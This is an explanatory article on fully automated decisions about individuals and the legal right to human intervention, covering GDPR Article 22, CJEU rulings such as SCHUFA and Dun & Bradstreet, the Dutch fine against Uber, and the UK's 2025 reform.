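# Fully automated decisions in practice and the legal right to human intervention

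## Fully automated decisions and the legal right to human intervention

A fully automated decision about a person is one that takes effect without any human having considered that person's case. For example, a benefits office's software checks a claim against an income limit and stops the payment, or a lender's software scores an application and the website shows a refusal. Several legal systems restrict significant decisions of this kind, meaning those with legal effects for the person or effects of similar weight. They usually provide a right to human intervention, which means that someone with authority to change the outcome looks at the case, either before the decision or afterwards if the person asks. The best-known such rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018.

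Public authorities, lenders and insurers nonetheless decide a great many cases without human involvement. Some lawyers and campaigners think much of that practice is illegal. Others would change the law to permit automation and guarantee a review afterwards, while some researchers doubt that requiring a human protects people very much. Much of the argument is about who looked at what, and when, so it helps to follow a single application.

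### One application, four arrangements

Ana, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a €5,000 loan through its website. Software collects her income, debts and repayment history and computes a credit score, which falls just below the bank's cut-off. What happens next depends on how the bank has set up its process.

Under full automation, the bank's website refuses Ana within seconds, without any employee seeing her name. The bank may still run a telephone line where staff reconsider refusals, an example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe. But staff review the refusal only if Ana calls, after it has taken effect, so the refusal itself remains a fully automated decision.

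A more cautious bank lets its software approve applications but not refuse them. Everyone who scores above the cut-off gets the money at once, while Ana, who scored below it, has her file sent to a loan officer. Passing a case to staff because the system cannot decide it, or is not allowed to, is called referral. Any refusal Ana receives now comes from a person, but her neighbour's approval, based on a better score, was fully automated. The bank can change the share of fully automated decisions by moving the cut-off.

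Now suppose the officer gets Ana's file along with two hundred others, each with "refuse" already filled in, and has the morning to confirm them. If he simply confirms them all, the review is nominal, because a human being has formally refused Ana but nobody has thought about her case. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning from Wagner and colleagues that people in the officer's position may rubber-stamp what the computer has prepared because they lack "the time, context or skills" for anything better. Some may also follow the computer to limit their own responsibility. Psychologists call the general tendency to trust a computer's advice automation bias.

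In a real human decision, the officer opens the file, sees that Ana changed jobs in March and that the software used her old salary, and lends her the money despite the score. This counts as a human decision because he considered the case before the bank decided (prior review) and had the power to approve or refuse the loan. The legal test that separates this from the morning of two hundred confirmations is meaningful human involvement. European data protection authorities hold that a superficial check is not enough, but Zuiderveen Borgesius, citing the lawyers Veale and Edwards, found it unclear how an organisation could make sure that its staff do more than that.

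A claim for housing benefit can go through the same four arrangements, but the claimant is in a weaker position than Ana, who can try another bank. AlgorithmWatch points out in *The algorithmic administration* that people dealing with the state have no choice of provider.

### Rule-based systems and learned models

Any of these arrangements can use one of two types of software. A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written. In Denmark, full entitlement to social welfare depends on whether a person worked more or less than 225 hours in the previous year, and a private consultancy built a tool to apply that condition automatically. The tool only had to add up hours, not predict anything, but according to AlgorithmWatch, many people still lost benefits through a software error. Municipalities then had to recheck every case by hand, which took thirty minutes to three hours per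 case.

The "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s were more ambitious systems of the same type that held specialists' knowledge of a narrow field. Zuiderveen Borgesius, citing the computer scientist Alpaydin, describes two weaknesses. Specialists had to supply all the knowledge, which took a lot of time and money, and true-or-false rules were poorly suited to matters of degree, such as whether somebody is old.

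To build a learned model, developers supply many past cases with their outcomes, and the software derives a decision rule from the characteristics that tend to go with each outcome. A credit score fitted to repayment records is the standard example. Nobody writes the decision rule, and often nobody can state it in a sentence. The model also reproduces whatever was wrong with the past cases. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a British medical school that selected students in the 1980s with a program fitted to its old admission files. The staff behind those files had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias.

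Article 22 covers both types. The test is whether a decision rests solely on automated processing of personal data, and the words "artificial intelligence" and "learning" do not appear in the article. The word "profiling" does appear, but only as something the processing may include. It is the GDPR's term for the automated evaluation of things like a person's work performance, economic situation or health. A simple income check is therefore automated processing even if it evaluates nobody's character or prospects.

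Several EU member states have recently defended this design. They objected that a special GDPR article on AI, proposed by the European Commission, would contradict the law's "technology neutral nature", according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The Council's presidency suggested dropping the article.

Data protection law applies only when somebody processes data about an identifiable person. Suppose a model contains the finding that 80% of people in a certain postcode pay their bills late. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that this finding is not personal data because it doesn't relate to a particular person. The law does apply once a lender uses the finding on a particular resident.

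### What Article 22 requires

The first paragraph of the article, in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions. Lawyers, including Zuiderveen Borgesius, generally read this as a prohibition in principle, so a bank needs an exception before it starts automating such decisions. On a literal reading, people would have to claim the right, and the bank could automate freely until a customer objected.

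The prohibition applies only to decisions, and it is hard to say who decides when one organisation computes a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender draws on it strongly.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied that reasoning two weeks later, in a case analysed in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025). The public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into groups with high, medium or low prospects, so that it could concentrate help on the middle group. The factors included age, gender, education, health and care responsibilities. A lower court had found Article 22 inapplicable because counsellors had the final say on the grouping. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed, holding that the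 calculated prospects could count as the automated decision if they strongly influenced the counsellors, even though staff were instructed not to accept the results unquestioningly. It sent the case back to the lower court.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. If a bank employee refuses a loan on a computer's recommendation, and does more than rubber-stamp it, the article does not apply. But after SCHUFA and the Austrian ruling, having a person at the end of the process is no longer enough on its own to keep lenders and agencies outside the article.

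Finally, the effect on the person must be legal or similarly significant. A spam filter's decisions are fully automated, but nobody has a right to contest them because their effects are too small. A decision on a pension or another benefit granted by law has legal effects. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of credit as an example of a similarly significant effect, and data protection authorities would include online prices so high that they shut someone out of a market. The article's wording isn't limited to unfavourable decisions, so the automatic approval of Ana's neighbour, which creates a debt, would seem to fall under it too.

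The prohibition has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A lender will normally rely on contract or consent, but the standard for consent is high. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, compare it with the standard for consent to medical treatment and conclude that in many contexts organisations cannot meet it. A bank that offers no other way to apply would probably struggle to meet it. Public authorities mostly need an authorising law, and the Austrian employment service had the further problem that no such law existed for its algorithm.

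The GDPR sets stricter conditions for special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions and trade union membership. An organisation may base a fully automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have suitable safeguards in both cases. The contract exception is not enough by itself, so an insurer that wants software to settle claims from medical records has fewer options than a bank that looks only at income and debts.

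The safeguards a person gets depend on the exception. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least give people a way to obtain human intervention, put their own view and contest the result. It must also tell them that it takes automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic involved, without which Ana would have little idea what to dispute on the telephone. But the paragraph that guarantees human intervention mentions only contract and consent. Where a statute authorises the automation, the statute must contain "suitable measures", and the legislature largely chooses what those are. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, which summarises the three exceptions together, says only that the measures "may include" human intervention. Somewhat oddly, Ana therefore has a firmer claim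 to a human under Article 22 than someone whose benefit a computer refuses under a statute, unless that statute provides for one.

The article therefore requires a person to consider the case before a significant decision takes effect, unless an exception applies. Under the contract or consent exception, the organisation doesn't have to involve a person until somebody complains.

### Where the rule came from

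A French data protection act of 1978 contained a provision on automated decisions, which became the basis for Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. Hardly anyone used Article 15, and Zuiderveen Borgesius calls it a dead letter. The directive as a whole was weakly enforced. Hoofnagle and colleagues mention that when the French regulator imposed its maximum fine on Facebook in 2017, it was €150,000. The GDPR kept the old rule in a similar form but introduced fines that can run to eight figures, which gave companies reason to care about a provision that courts had barely tested.

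The wording of Article 22 may soon change again. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would reword Article 22 to set out when organisations may automate decisions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, treats this as a move away from the general ban. Member states have since moved the text back towards the ban. The April note from the Council of the EU describes a compromise that preserves "the prohibition with limited exemptions".

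The same governments would loosen the contract exception, however. "Necessary" can be read to mean that a bank may not automate a decision a loan officer could make. The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would not rule out automation just because a human could also make the decision. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed their position on 21 October. Talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). A draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*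 (2026). The 2016 wording remains in force until the institutions agree.

### Other ways to write the law

Prohibition with exceptions is only one approach. A legislature can start from permission and attach safeguards, and the United Kingdom moved that way when it replaced its inherited copy of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The United States has no general rule. It developed the same basic privacy principles as Europe in the 1970s, but, as Hoofnagle and colleagues describe, applied them seriously only to the federal government and to credit reporting, and left many other uses of data to the general consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act obliges a creditor who turns someone down to give the specific reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them. It does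 not oblige the creditor to have a person look at the application. In Ohio, then, Ana could find out why the bank refused her without anyone there ever having to read her file. (The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, adds duties of human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk.)

### What the statistics count

The measured extent of full automation depends heavily on whether a statistic counts decisions, systems, firms or uses of AI. A hypothetical firm has 50 uses of AI that together produce 1,000,000 decisions a year. One use, the handling of small claims, settles 900,000 cases with no employee involved. In the other 49, an employee considers every case. Full automation is then 2% by use and 90% by decision. A survey that asked firms whether they take any fully automated decisions would record a yes. If the firm put employees on the small claims and took them off everything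 else, the figures would become 98% by use and 10% by decision.

All of these figures are correct. A regulator planning inspections may want to know how many systems run without human involvement, whereas a claimant who wants to know how likely a human is to be involved in their case needs the share of decisions made that way. But it is a mistake to infer that a firm reporting 90% automates more than one reporting 2% when the two firms count different things.

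Even the count by decision doesn't show how many automatic decisions were refusals. The automated share would be 90% whether all 900,000 automatic decisions were approvals, with every doubtful claim referred to staff, or tens of thousands of them were refusals.

A high share of automation is also not in itself a breach of Article 22. An insurer that settles nine claims in ten without staff complies if each of those decisions falls under an exception and its customers can reach a human with the authority to change the result. If health data are involved, it must also meet the stricter conditions. An insurer that automates only one decision in a thousand can still breach Article 22 if that decision is a significant refusal and no exception applies.

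## The view that current practice breaks the law

Many data protection authorities, digital rights groups and legal scholars think that companies and public bodies have been breaking Article 22 for years. They read it as a ban that applies whether or not anybody complains, but companies have often treated it as a weaker rule. Some automate decisions first and offer human intervention to anyone who objects. Others claim that an employee later in the process, often at a different company, makes the real decision. For a long time authorities rarely challenged either practice, but since late 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has backed the strict reading, and regulators have begun to act on it.

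### A ban or a right to object

The layout of the GDPR gives some support to the literal reading of Article 22, under which Ana's bank could automate decisions until she objected. The article is in the chapter on individual rights, near the rights of access, erasure and objection, which people have to exercise themselves.

That reading fits the first paragraph of the article but not the rest. If the rule protected only people who object, the consent exception would be almost pointless, because a customer who has explicitly consented to an automated decision is unlikely to object to it. And if the basic rule were only a right to ask for a human, the exception would remove that right and the safeguard of human intervention would restore nearly the same one. According to the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the regulation, automated decisions "should be allowed" in the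 excepted cases, which would be strange wording if companies could make them freely anyway.

There is also a practical argument that a right people must claim protects only those who know that a computer made the decision and that they can ask for human intervention. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in a survey the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had this right.

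In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the CJEU held that Article 22 contains "a prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if the affected person doesn't invoke it. The Court spent a single paragraph on the point and relied on the opinion of its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule. But it repeated later in the judgment that the law prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, so the wording is unlikely to be accidental. The point arguably didn't affect the outcome, since the woman in the case had complained.

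For a company, the difference mainly affects when it breaks the law and what it has to prove. Under a ban, it does so with its first automated refusal, and an authority can investigate without waiting for a complaint. The company must also identify the exception it relies on in advance and, under the GDPR's general principle of accountability, be able to show that it complies.

### The SCHUFA judgment

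Ana's bank computed its own score, so it was clearly the company that decided. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, instead calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

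OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender makes an automated decision, SCHUFA doesn't have to explain the logic behind it to OQ. The lender may have to explain it but generally can't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

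The CJEU examined three conditions, the first being whether a score can be a "decision". The GDPR doesn't define the term, but according to its recitals a decision "may include a measure", and one of their examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court concluded from this that the concept is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The second condition, that the decision rest solely on automated processing, was met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.

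The remaining condition was a legal or similarly significant effect, which depended on what lenders do with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on this description and did not itself investigate lending practice. If the description is right, the score largely determines the outcome before anyone at the bank reviews the application. The Court held that in those circumstances the agency makes an automated decision by establishing the score.

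The Court's ruling sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". Its reasoning also refers to a score that plays "a determining role", which doesn't help much with borderline cases. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose score is too low, while loan officers at another review such applicants' accounts and lend to 40 of every 100. The first bank draws strongly on the score in any ordinary sense and the second probably doesn't, although both bought the same score from the same agency. Whether the agency is making automated decisions therefore depends on how its clients use the score, which it may not know.

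SCHUFA's defence that its clients make the decisions fails when those clients nearly always follow the score. The Court worried that companies would otherwise avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another issue the decision. A loan officer, or a counsellor in the Austrian jobseekers' case, can still change this conclusion, but only by departing from the score often enough that it no longer determines the outcome.

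The CJEU did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law. The scoring could still be lawful under an exception to the ban. The Wiesbaden court could identify only one German provision that might authorise it, and doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR, because it covered only the use of scores, not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the ban if the provision was incompatible.

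The judgment also helps people whose cases a computer decides under a statute. The CJEU held that a statute authorising automated decisions must also provide for human intervention, so a benefit claimant has a stronger right to it than the article's wording suggests.

### What a company has to explain

The next judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused CK the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it needn't tell her any more, and lost in October 2019.

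The agency's explanation was not much use to CK. It said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and the score it sent her showed very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal over a payment of €10 a month. It supplied nothing further after losing the case. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nonetheless decided the agency had done enough, and CK had to sue again.

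The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

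The CJEU preferred a simpler explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and, as the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds, how it used them. It must do this even if its software is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because it wouldn't be concise and intelligible. It could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, the bank might tell Ana that the same application with €300 more in monthly income would have succeeded. She would probably notice at once that the bank had used her old salary.

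A company that believes disclosure would reveal its trade secrets must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR.

The Court ruled this way because people can't contest a decision they don't understand. The judgment also matters to those who think Article 22 is widely ignored, because without a right to an explanation many breaches would never be discovered. A refusal letter seldom shows whether anyone considered the case or how much a score bought from another company counted.

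### Rulings since then

Austrian courts and authorities have been the quickest to apply the two judgments. In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that a credit agency had given inadequate information about its automated decision-making, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The complaint dated from December 2018.

A clearer example of the ban at work is the case of a consumer who applied online to the Austrian electricity supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. It had used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The digital rights group noyb took up the case and complained in *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870* that the agency and its customers each passed responsibility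 for individual review to the other. SCHUFA had used much the same defence against OQ.

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, decided the August 2024 complaint about a year later. It reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved in the rejection, according to datenschutz notizen. It applied Article 22 to the agency, KSV1870, because the supplier had relied on the score as a decisive criterion. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from scoring the complainant for this kind of automated decision without consent. It also reprimanded both companies over transparency, according to noyb (2025). The prohibition protects only the complainant, but the reasoning would apply to anyone rejected by the same process.

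German courts have ruled both for and against companies in credit-scoring cases. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 an administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before site visits. But a Bavarian court held in 2025 that people can't use Article 22 to stop an agency from calculating or passing on scores unless they show concretely that someone's decision about them rested exclusively, or at least to a decisive extent, on the score. According to the ruling's headnotes in Gesetze Bayern, the state's legal database, the article does not protect against the mere creation of a probability value.

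This is compatible with reading the rule as a ban rather than a right that people must invoke. An authority can enforce a ban on its own initiative, but a person who sues still has to show that they were subject to a banned decision. That is hard in practice because the lender and the agency hold the evidence.

### The fine against Uber

These disputes were all about credit scores, but the largest penalty under Article 22 so far concerns work. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000. A human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, had filed a complaint covering 171 French drivers with the French authority in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

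The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, summarizes the findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from the platform while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The French authority, CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026).

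Uber disputes part of this. It told Sterling of Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Its systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud, for instance for taking a detour to inflate the fare. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, which makes them less serious but doesn't mean a human decided them. It also said that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. But disputing a suspension gives drivers a review on request, and the Dutch authority objected that nobody had reviewed the decisions beforehand. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being", its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement that PPC Land quotes.

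Uber also calls the fine disproportionate. It told Sterling that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, and the authority has not published a total. The fine reflects the size of the company more than the number of drivers. PPC Land calculates that it is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

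According to the Dutch authority, Uber has stopped the practice. The company has appealed, and the EDPB noted in October 2026 that there was no final court decision yet. Uber is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines from the same complaint, one of €10 million over information for drivers and one of €290 million over data transfers to the United States. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced up to then had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

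### How rarely authorities enforced the rule

The CJEU first determined the scope of Article 22 in SCHUFA, five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply (*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters). Without case law, a regulator that acted took a considerable legal risk, and a company that preferred a relaxed reading of the article could find lawyers to defend that reading.

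The enforcement gap is hard to quantify. The Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land, but that figure covers the whole GDPR. Public lists of fines don't provide a reliable figure either. In September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software, with no human input, wrongly declined credit applications from people with good scores. This appears to be a clear Article 22 case, and datenschutz notizen describe Hamburg as applying the SCHUFA line. Yet Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892*, an entry in a database of more than 3,000 GDPR fines, lists the articles breached as "Unknown" and files the case under general data processing principles, so a count of Article 22 fines from the database would miss it.

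The cases have also taken a long time. OQ waited more than five years after her complaint for the CJEU's answer, and the drivers' organisation waited six years for a fine that is still under appeal. The KSV1870 case took only about a year, perhaps because the SCHUFA judgment had already settled the main legal question.

Authorities now plan to look for breaches more systematically. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its joint enforcement action for 2027. The action will cover tools that screen job candidates, including AI-driven ones, and will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Each national authority can choose whether to take part. Recruitment was a predictable topic, since the GDPR's recitals have named "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example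 since 2016. An authority that examines employers directly doesn't have to wait for rejected candidates to work out that software rejected them, which few could do.

### How much practice is illegal

The legal half of the argument now looks strong. The view that Article 22 is a ban is no longer fringe, and neither is the view that the ban still applies to the agency when a human merely follows a score. Whether organisations widely break the ban is a separate question.

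The exceptions may cover many automated decisions. A lender with thousands of online applications a day can argue that it needs automation to enter into contracts, and the courts have not settled how strictly to read "necessary". National laws authorise many automated official decisions. The cases above don't show how often such arguments would succeed, since people rarely litigate over an automated approval or over a refusal that came with a clear explanation and a telephone number.

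A company that relies on an exception still breaks the law if it neglects the safeguards. Authorities and courts found that Dun & Bradstreet, KSV1870 and Uber all failed to give people enough information about what their systems did. If such failures are common, a fair amount of automation could be unlawful even where an exception applies. These breaches are easier to fix, however, because the company can keep automating its decisions if it writes better explanations and provides a way to contest the results.

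The number of breaches could also rise or fall depending on which effects count as significant. The Austrian Supreme Court has asked the CJEU whether an online retailer significantly affects a customer by refusing to let them pay in instalments based solely on an automated score, according to CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU's top court to clarify rules*. The request, the Oberster Gerichtshof's *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025), arose from a consumer association's case against the retailer Universal Versand. Online shops make decisions like this at the checkout all the time, and if they don't count as significant, a large volume of automated refusals falls outside Article 22. The authorities lean towards a wider reading. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern online platforms, do not rule out that showing someone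 particular content could be a "decision", notably where the consequences are serious. Breaches would be much more common under such a wide reading, but mainly because Article 22 would cover more decisions.

There is little evidence of how often this happens. Most of the rulings concern credit agencies in Austria and Germany, and they began with complaints by people who were annoyed enough, or had enough help from an organisation, to pursue them for years. The widest data come from a noyb initiative in which more than 2,400 people requested their records from the Austrian credit agency CRIF. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) analyses the queries that companies had made about these people and more than 28,000 scores that CRIF had sent out. CRIF's users included well-known banks, energy suppliers and phone companies. Scoring is clearly routine in Austria, even though the participants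 answered a campaign group's call and are not a random sample. But a record of a query doesn't show whether the company refused the customer or whether an employee looked at the application first.

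## The view that automation should be allowed with review afterwards

The British government, the European Commission and many businesses see the same gap between law and practice and want to change the law. They argue that Article 22 treats a human decision as the normal case, although online lenders and many public offices stopped working that way years ago. They would let organisations automate significant decisions but require them to tell people and offer a human review to anyone who disagrees. The United Kingdom has had a law of this kind since 5 February 2026, and the EU has been debating a milder version since November 2025.

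### Why permit automation by default

Supporters argue that most decisions about people are routine. If an applicant like Ana's neighbour earns a steady salary, owes little and has always repaid on time, a loan officer will approve the loan as the software did, only later. Yet on the strict reading of Article 22, the bank needs an exception even to approve his loan automatically. It is hard to see whom a compulsory check would protect in his case.

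Software also gives the same answer to the same data, while two loan officers can disagree about the same file. The bank can test the program on thousands of old applications before using it, and a correction benefits every later applicant. But a mistake also affects everyone, as Danish welfare claimants found when a program miscounted their working hours. Supporters therefore propose review on request to catch mistakes.

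They also think this is a better use of staff time. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications a day and has six loan officers, who work a total of 48 hours. If they must review every application, each one gets less than three minutes, and the review will soon be one in name only. If they review only the 50 refusals that applicants dispute, each gets almost an hour. An officer with an hour would probably notice that the software used Ana's old salary.

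Review afterwards helps Ana only if she asks for it. If 40 of that day's refusals were wrong and ten of those applicants complain, the other 30 wrong refusals stand, however carefully the officers review the complaints. Supporters have to show that people with good grounds for complaint do complain, or that the bank finds the other mistakes some other way.

It is less clear how much the old law held businesses back. The European AI Forum (2026) complains of legal uncertainty and compliance costs, but it is describing European data law in general. *What did the UK mean by smart data use*, a commentary published by the legal directory Chambers, says that businesses lobbying for freer automated decision-making often did not realise it was already legal in some circumstances. Before the reform, a lender could automate if it relied on the contract exception and offered a human review, but it could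 not be certain that a regulator would accept its reading of "necessary".

### What the UK changed

The UK's old Article 22, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces, was almost identical to the EU's. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The government brought the new rules into force with minimal notice, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The rules are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so a refusal made in January 2026 still falls under the old article.

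Article 22A defines the decisions that the rules cover, using the same test of a significant effect as the EU. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ..." in taking it, which puts into statute a test that European authorities had developed in guidance. A bank officer who confirms two hundred prepared refusals in a morning is not meaningfully involved in any ordinary sense, so the bank still has to follow the rules for fully automated decisions.

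The Act doesn't explain what makes involvement meaningful. It names only one factor that must be considered, which is how far the decision rests on profiling. A bank whose officers rely heavily on a credit score will therefore find it harder to claim that the officers made the decision. The person must also take part in the decision itself, so a telephone line for complaints doesn't count, and presumably neither does writing the software.

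The most important change is the removal of the general prohibition. An organisation may now automate a significant decision without relying on a contract, explicit consent or an authorising law, as long as it provides the safeguards. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data, such as a legitimate interest, but lenders already needed one. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* tells business clients that the change opens "new strategic opportunities".

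The change may matter even more to public bodies. Austria's employment service got into trouble partly because no law authorised its algorithm. A British agency still needs a legal basis for its task, but data protection rules no longer also require a law authorising the automation.

Article 22B still bans fully automating a significant decision that rests even partly on special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, not just the sensitive part. The second covers decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the law requires or authorises, but in both cases the processing must also meet the GDPR's test of substantial public interest. An insurer that wants software to settle claims from medical records has therefore gained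 little from the reform.

Article 22B also prevents organisations from combining two of the Act's relaxations. The Act created a new legal basis, recognised legitimate interests, for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. An organisation that relies on this basis, even in part, may not fully automate a significant decision.

For every fully automated significant decision that it may take, the organisation must provide four safeguards under Article 22C:

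- It gives the person information about the decision.
- It lets the person make representations.
- It enables the person to obtain human intervention.
- It enables the person to contest the decision.

These duties also apply where a statute authorises the automation. In the EU, the SCHUFA judgment was needed to secure human review in such cases. But Article 22C sets no deadline of its own for the review and does not suspend the decision while the review is pending.

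#### The minister's powers

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, change the scope of these rules by regulation. The minister can specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, and which kinds of decision have a similarly significant effect. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they cannot normally amend them.

The minister's power over the safeguards is narrower. The minister can add to them, specify how and when organisations must provide them, and rule out measures as inadequate, but cannot amend Article 22C. But the definitions determine whether Article 22C applies. If a minister declared that an officer who glances at a score for ten seconds is meaningfully involved, the bank would not owe Ana any of the four safeguards, and the restriction on sensitive data would not apply either.

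#### Police and intelligence services

The same Act has separate rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, and these cover only decisions with adverse effects. These bodies may withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Unlike Ana, a suspect whom the police cannot inform therefore gets a human review without asking for it.

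The test is looser for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never did.

### The regulator's draft guidance

Much now depends on how the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, interprets these articles. It consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

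Under the draft guidance, organisations must tell people which aspects of their own case influenced the outcome, and repeating the general privacy notice is not enough, as Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports. This is close to what the CJEU required of Dun & Bradstreet. If the ICO keeps this requirement, a bank would have to tell Ana something about the income figure it used, which would give her a reason to call. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government's description of the new law as a "more permissive framework", but says the length of the guidance suggests that organisations still have a lot to comply with.

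The ICO does not appear to have published a final version of the guidance by early December 2026. Its *ADM impact assessment*, also a draft, weighs efficiency gains against questions of fairness and covers only the effects of the guidance, not those of the Act.

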